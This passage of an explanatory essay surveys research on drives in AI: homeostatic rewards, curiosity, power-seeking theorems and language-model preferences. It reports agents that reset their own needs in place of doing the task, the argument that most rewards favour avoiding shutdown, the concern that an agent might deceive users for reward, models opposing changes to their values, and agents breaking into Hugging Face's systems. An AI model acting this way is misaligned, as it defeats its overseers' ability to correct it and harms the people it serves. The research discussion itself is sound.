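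Mikeda and Goertzel replace the bodily needs with ones that make sense in a conversation, such as competence, affiliation, reducing uncertainty and staying within legitimate bounds. If a student arrives in distress, the agent's needs for nurturing, affinity and competence become less satisfied, its arousal rises, and it chooses to empathize and then suggest a breathing exercise. On another occasion, it might choose to say nothing. Because an agent that nurtured as much as possible would be unbearable, this one acts to keep each need within an acceptable range.

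This is only a plan for a machine. It also addresses a slightly different question from the one Man and Damasio raise. Affiliation is a very human need, but Mikeda and Goertzel include it because it suits a companion. Their research assistant has the same structure, with less weight on nurturing and more on curiosity. A designer could presumably keep replacing needs until none was recognisably human.

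### What a meal is worth

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes how a need can produce a reward. Each need has a set point, the level at which the body does best. The drive is the distance between the current level and the set point, and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces that distance. If an animal has several needs, each is one dimension of a space, and the drive is the distance from the animal's current state to the ideal point in that space.

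A simple version uses one need and squares the distance. If the set point is 100, then:

drive = (100 − level)²

reward = drive before − drive after

| Level before a meal of 20 units | Level after | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 1,600 − 400 = 1,200 |
| 70 | 90 | 900 − 100 = 800 |
| 90 | 110 | 100 − 100 = 0 |
| 100 | 120 | 0 − 400 = −400 |

The same meal is very rewarding to a hungry animal but not to one that is nearly full, because it leaves the second animal as far above its set point as it was below it before eating. Most artificial rewards don't depend on need in this way. A program that gets a point for each coin receives the same reward for the thousandth coin as for the first.

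The rewards also cancel out. An animal that lets its level fall from 80 to 60 loses 1,200, and eating its way back to 80 earns exactly 1,200, so it gains nothing by starving itself before a meal. Over any period, the total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so it can never exceed the drive at the start. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that seeks this kind of reward will also keep its body stable.

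Some researchers think such limits would make machines safer, because a machine whose needs can be satisfied has less reason to go to extremes. This is only a partial advantage over the coffee robot, because hunger returns, so a machine with artificial hunger would still have a reason to guard its charger.

Several projects have given machines such needs. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), for example, an agent's drive rises as its energy and time run low, which discourages it from wasting either.

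### When the agent can reset its own hunger

An animal that could switch off its hunger directly might never eat. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether the limit on homeostatic reward prevents similar behavior in machines.

In the main task, an agent in a small grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Its three needs were to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew with time. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, 0.75 at the start, so relieving needs could never earn the agent more than 0.75 in total. Reaching the goal earned a separate reward of up to 1. In some runs, Metoyer also gave the agent an action that reset all three needs to zero.

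These are the results for one of the settings, with 20 runs in each condition:

| What the agent had | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Reward for the goal only | 11 |
| Goal reward and needs | 20 |
| Goal reward, needs and a free reset | 1 |
| The same, with a cost of 0.01 per reset | 3 |
| The same, with a cost of 0.1 per reset | 20 |

Across four settings, agents with the free reset learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In a second task, agents with the reset never learned in 20 runs, while agents without it learned in all 20.

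The agents collected over 90% of the maximum reward available from relief, but an agent that reset its needs once or twice and then went to the goal would have earned about twice as much. Most of the failed agents had come across the goal early in training but never learned to return to it. Metoyer suspects that frequent small rewards for relief drowned out the rare reward for the goal, but did not test this explanation.

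A limit on the reward removes the incentive to abandon the task but does not guarantee that the machine will learn to do it. This result comes from two small puzzles and one learning method, PPO, and a different method might do better. A modest penalty for each reset also solved the problem. LeCun's rule that nothing may tamper with the intrinsic cost would not have been enough by itself, because the agents changed the need levels used to calculate the reward without changing the reward rule.

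In the same experiments, giving agents needs raised the number of successful runs from 11 to 20. The improvement probably came from one-time rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, since agents learned about as quickly when their needs never grew back. A designer could provide such rewards without giving the agent any hunger. A need to see new things produced at most 11 successful runs out of 20, compared with 17 for an ordinary novelty bonus.

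Built-in needs can even hinder learning. *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (2026) describes an agent that learned a simple form of ping-pong while trying to satisfy needs such as happiness and novelty. When avoiding bad feedback counted for as much as getting good feedback, the punishment discouraged the agent from trying anything new. It learned more slowly, and in some versions of the game it never learned to play.

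### Predicting that one will be fed

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has no separate reward. The agent uses a model to predict its own sensations and acts to make those predictions come true. Its needs are part of the predictions. A healthy animal expects to be fed and warm, so hunger is a kind of prediction error, which eating corrects. Supporters of the theory use the same idea to explain why an animal that wants to avoid surprises doesn't spend its life in a dark room. It would soon get hungry there, contrary to its prediction.

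An active-inference agent scores each plan by adding its risk and its ambiguity, and it favors plans with lower totals. Risk is how much the sensations the plan is expected to produce differ from the ones the agent prefers. Ambiguity is how little the agent could learn from those sensations about its real situation. The agent therefore tends to look after its body and keep itself informed.

In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026), Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues used the theory to study competing needs. Their agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, two with food and two with water. Its food and water levels fell at every step, and it died if either reached zero. One version of the agent read each of its internal signals correctly 65% of the time. Another read the signal for the need it believed was most urgent correctly 90% of the time, but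 read the others less accurately to compensate.

The second version survived 41% of its trials, and the first survived 20%. The task was hard even for an agent that knew the true layout and rules, which survived about 66%. An agent made to attend to its least urgent need did worse than the version that spread its attention evenly. In these runs, the researchers had switched off the part of the score that rewards gathering information, so the second version's advantage came from looking after the body.

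The experiment shows that an agent with several needs does better if it notices the most pressing one. Intelligence in this world meant little more than finding food and water in time, however, and the experiment can't show whether needs make an agent more intelligent because all the agents had them.

### A drive that nobody wrote

The researchers discussed so far all assumed that a designer chooses the needs. In *ARTIFICIAL ID*, Shkolnikov (2026) instead let something like a drive develop by selection. A program with 20 adjustable numbers controlled a simulated bacterium as it moved around a dish. Each program had a limited lifetime, which ran down 20 times more slowly near food. When a program's lifetime ran out, a slightly altered copy of a surviving program took over the same body. No program received a reward or an instruction to look for food.

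In a world where the bacterium had only outdated information about the food's location, the programs came to use a sensor that detected nearby food. They kept the bacterium close to food for 68%, 74% and 86% of the time in three runs, while a constant push in one direction could achieve at most 40.5%. Shkolnikov then swapped left and right in the sensor. Programs that could no longer change steered away from the food and spent less than 1% of their time near it, but populations still changing recovered in all three runs.

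In an easier world, selection produced programs that ignored the sensors and pushed the body steadily backwards, which happened to keep it just inside the feeding area. Shkolnikov had expected them to learn to steer. Selection can therefore produce a drive that nobody designed, but it may not be the drive the experimenter intended.

Shkolnikov's larger proposal is to connect a drive of this kind to a language model. The drive would determine which activities to continue or drop, and the language model would work out how to carry them out. Building this would directly test whether a system's intelligence and motivations can come from separate sources, but he has not done so. The bacterium's program was deliberately too small to reason, so the experiment shows that a drive can exist without general intelligence, which was already known from simple animals.

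## Agents trained on rewards that no animal has

Shkolnikov's simulated bacteria ended up seeking food, as real ones do. Game-playing programs are trained on rewards that would mean nothing to an animal, and some have become much better players than people. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It was given the rules of chess but no human games to learn from.

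AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. For each position, its network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win. A search program used these suggestions to look several moves ahead and find a better move than the network would have found alone. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict the game's result. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

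Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, was pleased that AlphaZero had a dynamic style like his own, often giving up pieces to attack. A person who plays that way may enjoy taking risks, but AlphaZero's training rewarded attacks only insofar as they improved its chance of winning.

In 2019, DeepMind built MuZero without giving it the rules of the games either. MuZero learned a world model that predicted only what it needed to choose a move: the next reward, the likely final result and the moves worth considering. It matched AlphaZero at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and also learned 57 Atari video games. The learning method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that mastered Go could not play chess.

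### Practising inside a world model

DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated world. A player has to work through a chain of 12 items that begins with a log and ends with the diamond, and the program earned a point the first time it got each item in a game. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, explain how it learns, and Nature published the work in 2025. The process has five parts, which run at the same time:

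1. The program plays the game and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it received.
2. Its world model learns from these recordings. It compresses each image into a short description, then learns to predict the next description, the reward and whether the game will continue.
3. Starting from stored moments, the program imagines what would happen over the next 16 steps, which is less than a second of play. It does this without touching the game.
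4. A network called the critic estimates how much reward would follow from each imagined situation, including reward that would come after the 16 steps.
5. A network called the actor becomes more likely to choose actions that turned out better than the critic expected. The actor then plays the real game, without planning ahead, and produces new recordings.

The program tries to maximise its total future reward, but it values later rewards less:

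return = first reward + 0.997 × second reward + 0.997² × third reward + …

At this discount rate, a diamond 1,000 steps away (50 seconds of play) counts for only about 5% of its value. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond, so at the start it is too far away to have much influence, and the points for logs and pickaxes matter a great deal.

Every Dreamer agent trained on the task found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play. The other algorithms in the comparison got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. An earlier system, VPT, had found diamonds by learning from recordings of human players and using 720 graphics processors for nine days. Training Dreamer also took nine days, but on one graphics processor and without human recordings.

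This was a major achievement, but Dreamer still obtained diamonds only occasionally, according to *TransDreamerV3* (2025). Hafner and colleagues had also made blocks easier to break, because breaking them normally requires holding a key down, which is hard for a program that picks its actions partly at random. Dreamer used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, but it learned each kind of task from scratch. Hafner and colleagues list a single world model for many fields as future work.

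Another experiment tested where Dreamer's knowledge comes from. In one version, the rewards could not shape the world model's descriptions, and in another, the images could not. Removing the images' influence did much more damage. Most of what Dreamer learned about its world therefore came from self-supervised learning, while the reward determined how it used that knowledge and which parts of the world it encountered. This fits Byrnes's view that prediction trains perception and reward trains choice.

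Part of Dreamer's reward in Minecraft crudely resembled pain. The program's public code subtracts a little reward when the player loses health and adds a little when health returns.

### How general are these agents?

A later version, Dreamer 4, learned its world model from recordings of people playing Minecraft and then practised inside the model. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron one in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. It used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, but followed a series of prompts specifying which item to get next. The results show how much an agent can learn by practising inside a world model, though they cover only one game.

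DeepMind's AdA is better evidence that a single reward-trained agent can handle unfamiliar problems. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes training it on an enormous variety of small tasks in a simulated 3D world. After training, AdA could work out the hidden rules of a new task within minutes, about as fast as people did. But all the tasks involved moving simple objects around in the same kind of world, so AdA's range of abilities was much narrower than that of a person who can cook, argue and do accounts.

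As of October 2026, no agent that learned from reward alone seems to have come close to general intelligence. The systems with much broader abilities are language models, which also learn from reward but are first trained on a vast amount of human writing.

### Curiosity as a reward for being wrong

Dreamer earned points throughout its search for a diamond, but in the 1984 game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, get past a rolling skull and reach a key before scoring anything. DeepMind's first well-known Atari program scored zero because pressing buttons at random almost never got it to the key.

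Deepak Pathak and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). Their program tried to predict what it would see after each action, and its own mistakes earned it a reward:

curiosity reward = (predicted summary of the next view − actual summary)²

The summary was meant to leave out irrelevant details. To produce it, the researchers trained a network to guess each action from the views before and after it. Recording things that the program couldn't affect did little to improve these guesses, so the training did little to encourage it.

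In Super Mario Bros., the program got through more than 30% of the first level without receiving any points from the game. It also learned to dodge or kill enemies, although it earned nothing directly for either. Pathak and colleagues suggest that when Mario keeps dying, the program sees only a small part of the level, which soon becomes familiar and stops producing the prediction errors it is rewarded for. If so, the program learned to avoid dying without any fear of death, because dying reduced its reward.

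In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), some of the same researchers trained programs on 54 games and simulations with curiosity as the only reward. When two of these programs played Pong against each other with no reward for winning, they learned to keep the ball going for as long as possible.

The same study demonstrated a failure known as the noisy TV problem. The researchers put a television in a maze and gave the agent a button that changed the picture at random. The agent could never predict the next picture, so it kept getting curiosity reward from the television and learned to reach the end of the maze much more slowly.

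Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the program something else to predict. One network, with random settings that never change, turns each screen into an arbitrary list of numbers. A second network learns to predict that list, and its error is the program's reward. The error is small on screens like those it has seen many times and large on new ones. Because the program doesn't have to predict which screen comes next, a television with a few channels stops producing much reward once the program has seen them all. A television that never repeated itself might still keep producing it.

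With this bonus added to the game's own points, the program averaged about 8,150 on Montezuma's Revenge. An average human player scores about 4,750, and the same learning method without the bonus scored about 2,500. Burda and colleagues believe their program was the first to beat the human average without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal data.

Once the program had collected all the points it knew how to get, it kept jumping back and forth over the skull and moving between deadly laser gates, which an observer might have called thrill-seeking. Burda and colleagues think it did so because it had rarely seen those situations, which are difficult to survive.

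Engineered curiosity only partly resembles human curiosity, and the agents that have it lack most other human drives. People also explore for its own sake, but few would watch television static for long, because they would soon realise they could learn nothing from it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal from the early 1990s is closer to human curiosity because it rewards a program for getting better at predicting rather than for being wrong. People are also especially curious about certain subjects, such as other people's love lives, and a bonus for seeing new screens would not produce that interest.

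### Is reward enough?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and three colleagues proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that perception, language, social intelligence and every other ability associated with intelligence could develop in an agent that simply tries to maximise its reward in a rich enough environment. The reward could be very simple. In one of their examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually set up a pebble-collecting corporation.

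No person shares that goal, but much of the behaviour on the list is familiar. The pebble collector would have to understand what people want, even though its own goal included none of those things.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues disputed the claim in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argued that a single number represents competing aims poorly, because an agent that has learned one fixed trade-off between them will adapt slowly when priorities change. David Abel and colleagues, who included two of Silver's co-authors, proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks don't fit the usual kind of reward function. For example, a robot might be allowed to go in any direction as long as it never changes direction. No reward that depends only on the robot's current position and action can express that task.

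Engineers could get around both problems with a richer reward or a better memory, but the amount of experience an agent needs is a more serious problem. An agent that starts with random movements won't found a corporation by chance, just as early Atari programs didn't reach the key in Montezuma's Revenge. Silver and colleagues say they can't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn, so their hypothesis may be true but of little use to someone who wants to build an intelligent machine this century.

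Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a more practical proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that systems which learn mainly from human data are running out of good data and will struggle to go beyond what people know. They proposed that future agents learn mostly from their own actions, over months or years, with rewards based on measurements such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. For a user who asked to get fitter, a separate network would choose which measurements to reward, and it would adjust the mix if the user was unhappy with the results.

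Byrnes replied that this plan has an unsolved safety problem. An agent that gets reward when its user seems satisfied has a reason to deceive or pressure the user, and nothing in the plan would make it care about the user apart from that reward. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice bad effects and correct the reward gradually. That could work well while the agent is weak, but it depends on the agent not learning to influence the people making the corrections.

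Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue this approach. Sequoia and Nvidia invested at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*, although the company had no product, revenue or public roadmap. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, announced its backing in April and said the company aims to build agents that discover new knowledge for themselves. Nvidia is also helping the company design computing infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that six cofounders had joined Silver. The investment reflects confidence in Silver's record, but the company has not yet shown publicly that its method works.

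### Why most rewards favour staying on

The pebble collector would have to stay switched on to collect pebbles, and so would an agent that wanted almost anything else in the future. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a version of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, partly in response to LeCun and Zador's *Don't Fear the Terminator*.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. One shuts it down for good. The other keeps it on and lets it choose one of three rooms to stay in forever. Each of the four outcomes has a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties, and only the final outcome counts. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four require staying on, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. With 99 rooms, the probability would be 99%.

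The theorem does not depend on random rewards. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these put the 10 on shutdown, and the other 18 put it on a room, which makes staying on optimal. Turner and colleagues prove something similar for much more complicated environments. Roughly, if the possible futures after one action include a relabelled copy of those after another, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second.

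"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as how well an agent could do from its current state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each end state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, an agent with one possible end state has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can choose between two has a power of 2/3. Shutdown leaves only one end state, so avoiding it usually counts as seeking power.

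In Pac-Man, for example, the game stops on one final screen when a ghost catches the player, whereas a player who survives can still reach thousands of different situations. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the usual Pac-Man score.

This result is a good answer to the claim that a machine would avoid being switched off only if it had a human-like survival instinct. But it describes optimal behaviour, and trained agents are rarely optimal outside very simple problems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) partly addresses this limitation by extending the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing their settings can direct them towards different outcomes.

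Another gap is that a trained agent, like the one that collected keys, may not be trying to maximise its reward. Turner has since criticised his own theorem on these grounds. The curious Mario program suggests that trained agents can still learn to stay alive for the sake of something else, although one video game is weak evidence of how often this will happen.

Counting reward functions is also a strange way to predict what engineers will build, since they don't pick rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, even though most rearrangements of those values would favour acting differently.

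Thorstad also replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland had ten such states in the example above, the same calculation would make it the best choice with probability 10/13. Either most agents would choose to count sheep forever, which would give engineers an easy way to make them harmless, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. The second is more plausible, but it means that the number of available states doesn't determine what an agent will want. The figure of 3/4 likewise depends on treating the three rooms as three separate chances of finding something better than shutdown.

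In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are chosen at random. He finds that in a single decision between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, provided that her desires are as likely to be a given amount above average as below it. If chance picked the room in the example above, staying on would therefore be optimal only half the time, instead of three quarters of the time. The difference comes entirely from the agent's ability to choose a room later.

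Gallow finds that Sia, an agent with random desires, tends to favour actions that leave her more choices, that leave less to chance and that keep her desires as they are. But he finds no general tendency towards survival or acquiring resources. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. If she makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing leads to more choices.

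The Russian roulette game is artificial, and in most real situations a dead agent has fewer choices, but the game shows that keeping options open is not the same as staying alive. Gallow also points out that if Sia's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. He concludes that predictions of catastrophe need evidence about the desires that real machines will probably have.

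Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea, arguing that power is useful for most final goals. But he also argues that it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction that agents will seek power becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete power. On this basis, it would be hard to predict which of two chemical suppliers a solar-cell machine would choose, but easier to predict what it would do if it could take control of every supplier at once.

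## Language models, which are built unlike brains but trained on human writing

Language models can do far more than agents trained on reward alone, and they are the closest thing researchers have to a working test of whether general intelligence needs human-like motivations. The test is awkward because, although engineers did not design these models to resemble brains, people with the usual human drives wrote almost everything the models learn from.

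### How a transformer differs from a brain

Artificial neural networks descend from a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who treated each brain cell as a switch that is either on or off. Real brains contain a far greater variety of cells, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) points out. Language models still use very simple artificial neurons. Their usual design, the transformer, produces text as follows:

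1. Software splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers.
2. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model collects relevant information from earlier tokens, a step known as attention, and updates every list.
3. After the last layer, the final list gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and starts again.

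The model learns to do this by self-supervised learning, which here means guessing the next token in a vast quantity of text.

Signals in a brain travel in loops, and activity continues without outside input, whereas a transformer passes signals through its layers in one direction and does nothing until somebody supplies text. The neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues add, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that a conversation doesn't change the connections inside the model, so the model forms no lasting memory of the conversation. They also note that the model has no body to send it signals of pleasure or pain. In terms of Byrnes's model of the brain, a finished language model is like a learning subsystem that has stopped learning and has no steering subsystem.

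### How general are language models?

MuZero needed a separate network for every game, but a single language model can work in many fields. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The model could identify what a protein does from its raw sequence, notice a bug in a piece of code, and recognise that some search results contained planted instructions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on OpenAI's models exploited security weaknesses in July 2026 to break into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In mathematics, a model published in January 2025 scored far above the average human entrant on a hard American competition for school students.

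LeCun still denies that this approach leads to human-level intelligence. According to The Indian Express's *‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun calls AGI overrated*, he argued in January 2026 that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions and therefore can't plan. He added that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about ten hours, while companies have used millions of hours of training data without producing a fully self-driving car.

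The claim about planning looks too strong. Gurnee and colleagues found that a Claude model completing a rhyming couplet had selected the rhyme word "fight" before it began the second line. When they replaced the internal pattern for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the model had selected the word before the rhyme to fit it. Breaking into a company's systems over several days also takes some kind of planning. LeCun's point about speed of learning is better, although self-driving cars are not language models.

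Byrnes doesn't think today's language models could develop language, science and industry without anybody to copy, as people did. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has criticised neural networks for decades, also complains that they are unreliable. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) compares current agents to cars with defective brakes and wants companies to withdraw them. Unreliability may be a good reason not to sell them, but it doesn't rule out general intelligence, since many people are generally intelligent and still unreliable.

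Language models now have a good deal of general intelligence, at least at solving problems, but they are weaker at learning. What a model works out in one conversation isn't available in the next unless somebody saves it in a file or uses it for further training.

### From anybody's wants to one character's

A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) explains that representing how people feel therefore helps a model predict what they will write or do next. Representing what they want presumably helps too. A model trained only to predict text has no settled wants of its own, but it can express anybody's. For example, it will continue a miser's diary with a miser's worries about money, and a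 monk's letters with a monk's worries.

The next stage trains the model to write as one character, a helpful assistant. Developers typically show it examples of good conversations. They then train a second network to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use that network's scores as a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs of answers to train a network that scores helpfulness, and 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe to train one that scores safety. Another model compared the answers in the helpfulness pairs, so those preferences came from people only indirectly.

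Developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation. Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people and fictional characters. This can cause harmless errors, as when an earlier Claude model claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A model could acquire a dislike of insults or an interest in its own survival in the same way, even if no developer asked for either.

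### A model rewarded for right answers

In a third stage, developers reward the model for completing tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing programs. DeepSeek applied this stage directly to a network that had learned to predict text, skipping the usual training as an assistant. This produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental model that did so well in the mathematics competition.

The reward had two parts. The model earned one part for a correct final answer, which a simple program could check, and the other for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. Nobody scored the reasoning itself. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared each one with the rest of the group:

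advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the formatting reward. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

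Over 10,400 rounds of this training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took its most common answer from several attempts at each problem. Its reasoning also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often in its reflections.

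This partly supports Byrnes's view that thinking needs reward. But the model solved some of the problems before it had received any reward, and it had learned from text that included a great deal of human reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025) compares other models before and after similar training. Given many attempts at each problem, the models solved at least as many problems before the reward training as after it. This suggests that reward mostly taught them to pick good lines of reasoning they could already produce, which is still very useful.

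DeepSeek also used the models it had trained with rewards to train smaller ones, which then reasoned better than the same models without this training. So a network can pick up rewarded habits of thought by copying another network that has them. Byrnes could fairly reply that the first network still needed rewards to learn them.

The reward scored correct answers and tidy formatting, which is nothing like hunger, fear or a wish for approval. Whatever the reward's exact role, training with it made the network strong at mathematics. But the network had already been trained on human writing, so the result doesn't show that the same reward would work on an untrained one.

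DeepSeek-R1-Zero also behaved rather unlike a person. It mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning and was worse at writing and general questions. To make the public version, DeepSeek-R1, the company added conversational examples, the two judges and a reward for sticking to one language. The language reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

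### Would you prefer a parrot?

A model trained to be an assistant will answer questions about its preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers form a consistent set of values. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers to keep the order from affecting the results.

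They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², because answers vary from one asking to the next. The chance of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1.2 and property rights have 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

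The larger models fitted this description well. They rarely preferred one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Such cycles appeared in fewer than 1% of cases for the largest models, whereas random choices would produce them a quarter of the time. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

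Some of the values look like self-interest, and others don't:

| Subject | What the models' choices implied |
|---|---|
| The model's own wellbeing | GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, put its own above that of a middle-class American |
| Human lives | GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan |
| Changes to the model's values | Larger models were more opposed |
| Power gained by coercion | Larger models were generally more opposed |
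| Other kinds of power | Models were moderately in favour, whatever their size |
| Money now or later | GPT-4o discounted delayed payments in roughly the way people do |

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, but add that their results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values. The utilities of different companies' models became more alike as the models grew larger, and the researchers suspect overlapping training text is the reason. If so, the models' preferences come largely from what people have written.

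Pooling the answers from both orders is a reasonable way to remove order bias, but it hides how much an answer depended on the layout of the question. If a model picks "A" every time, whichever outcome is labeled "A", pooling makes it look indifferent between the outcomes, even though its answers didn't depend on them. The questions also had no option for answering that two lives are equally valuable.

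Other researchers have found that such details matter a lot. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues gave models a well-known political questionnaire. The models' answers changed when they were no longer forced to choose an option, and changed again when they could write freely. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that the cultural preferences of leading models shifted with how the questions were presented. A model that agreed with one culture on some issues did not reliably agree with it on others.

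These studies asked different questions from *Utility Engineering*, so they don't refute it. A model could be consistent about parrots and fires but erratic about politics. Still, the studies make it risky to treat any one figure, such as the ten-to-one ratio, as a fact about what a model values. The choices were also hypothetical, so the models gave up nothing by answering.

### Whose preferences are they?

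The same research on utilities hints at another explanation, that the helpful assistant may be just a role the model is playing. To compare the models' politics with those of real politicians, Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer as each politician would, and worked out the politicians' utilities from its answers. The method therefore measures the preferences of a role as readily as any preferences of the model's own.

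Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) defended this view in *Role play with large language models*, using the example of a guessing game. A person who thinks of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it has a particular object in mind throughout, but a language model may have none. If the player gives up and has the model generate its answer several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. On this view, the model likewise maintains a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation continues, rather than committing to one.

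The role-playing explanation accounts for most of the evidence about preferences. Larger models play a part more consistently, so their choices are more coherent. Rewording a prompt can suggest a slightly different part, which changes the answers. When an assistant says it doesn't want to be switched off, it may be writing what a character in its position would say, and many films and novels are about machines in that position.

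This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that plays a frightened character can take a frightened character's actions. If the agent has access to a company's email and bank account, the company will care much more about what it does than about whether its fear is genuine. Researchers can now partly determine whether anything inside the model drives those actions.

### Making a model more hostile

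Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and for each one had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern specific to that emotion that they call an emotion vector.

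The vectors respond to meaning as well as to words. In one test, a user said how many milligrams of a painkiller they had just taken, and the researchers changed only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The readings for several emotions changed with the dose.

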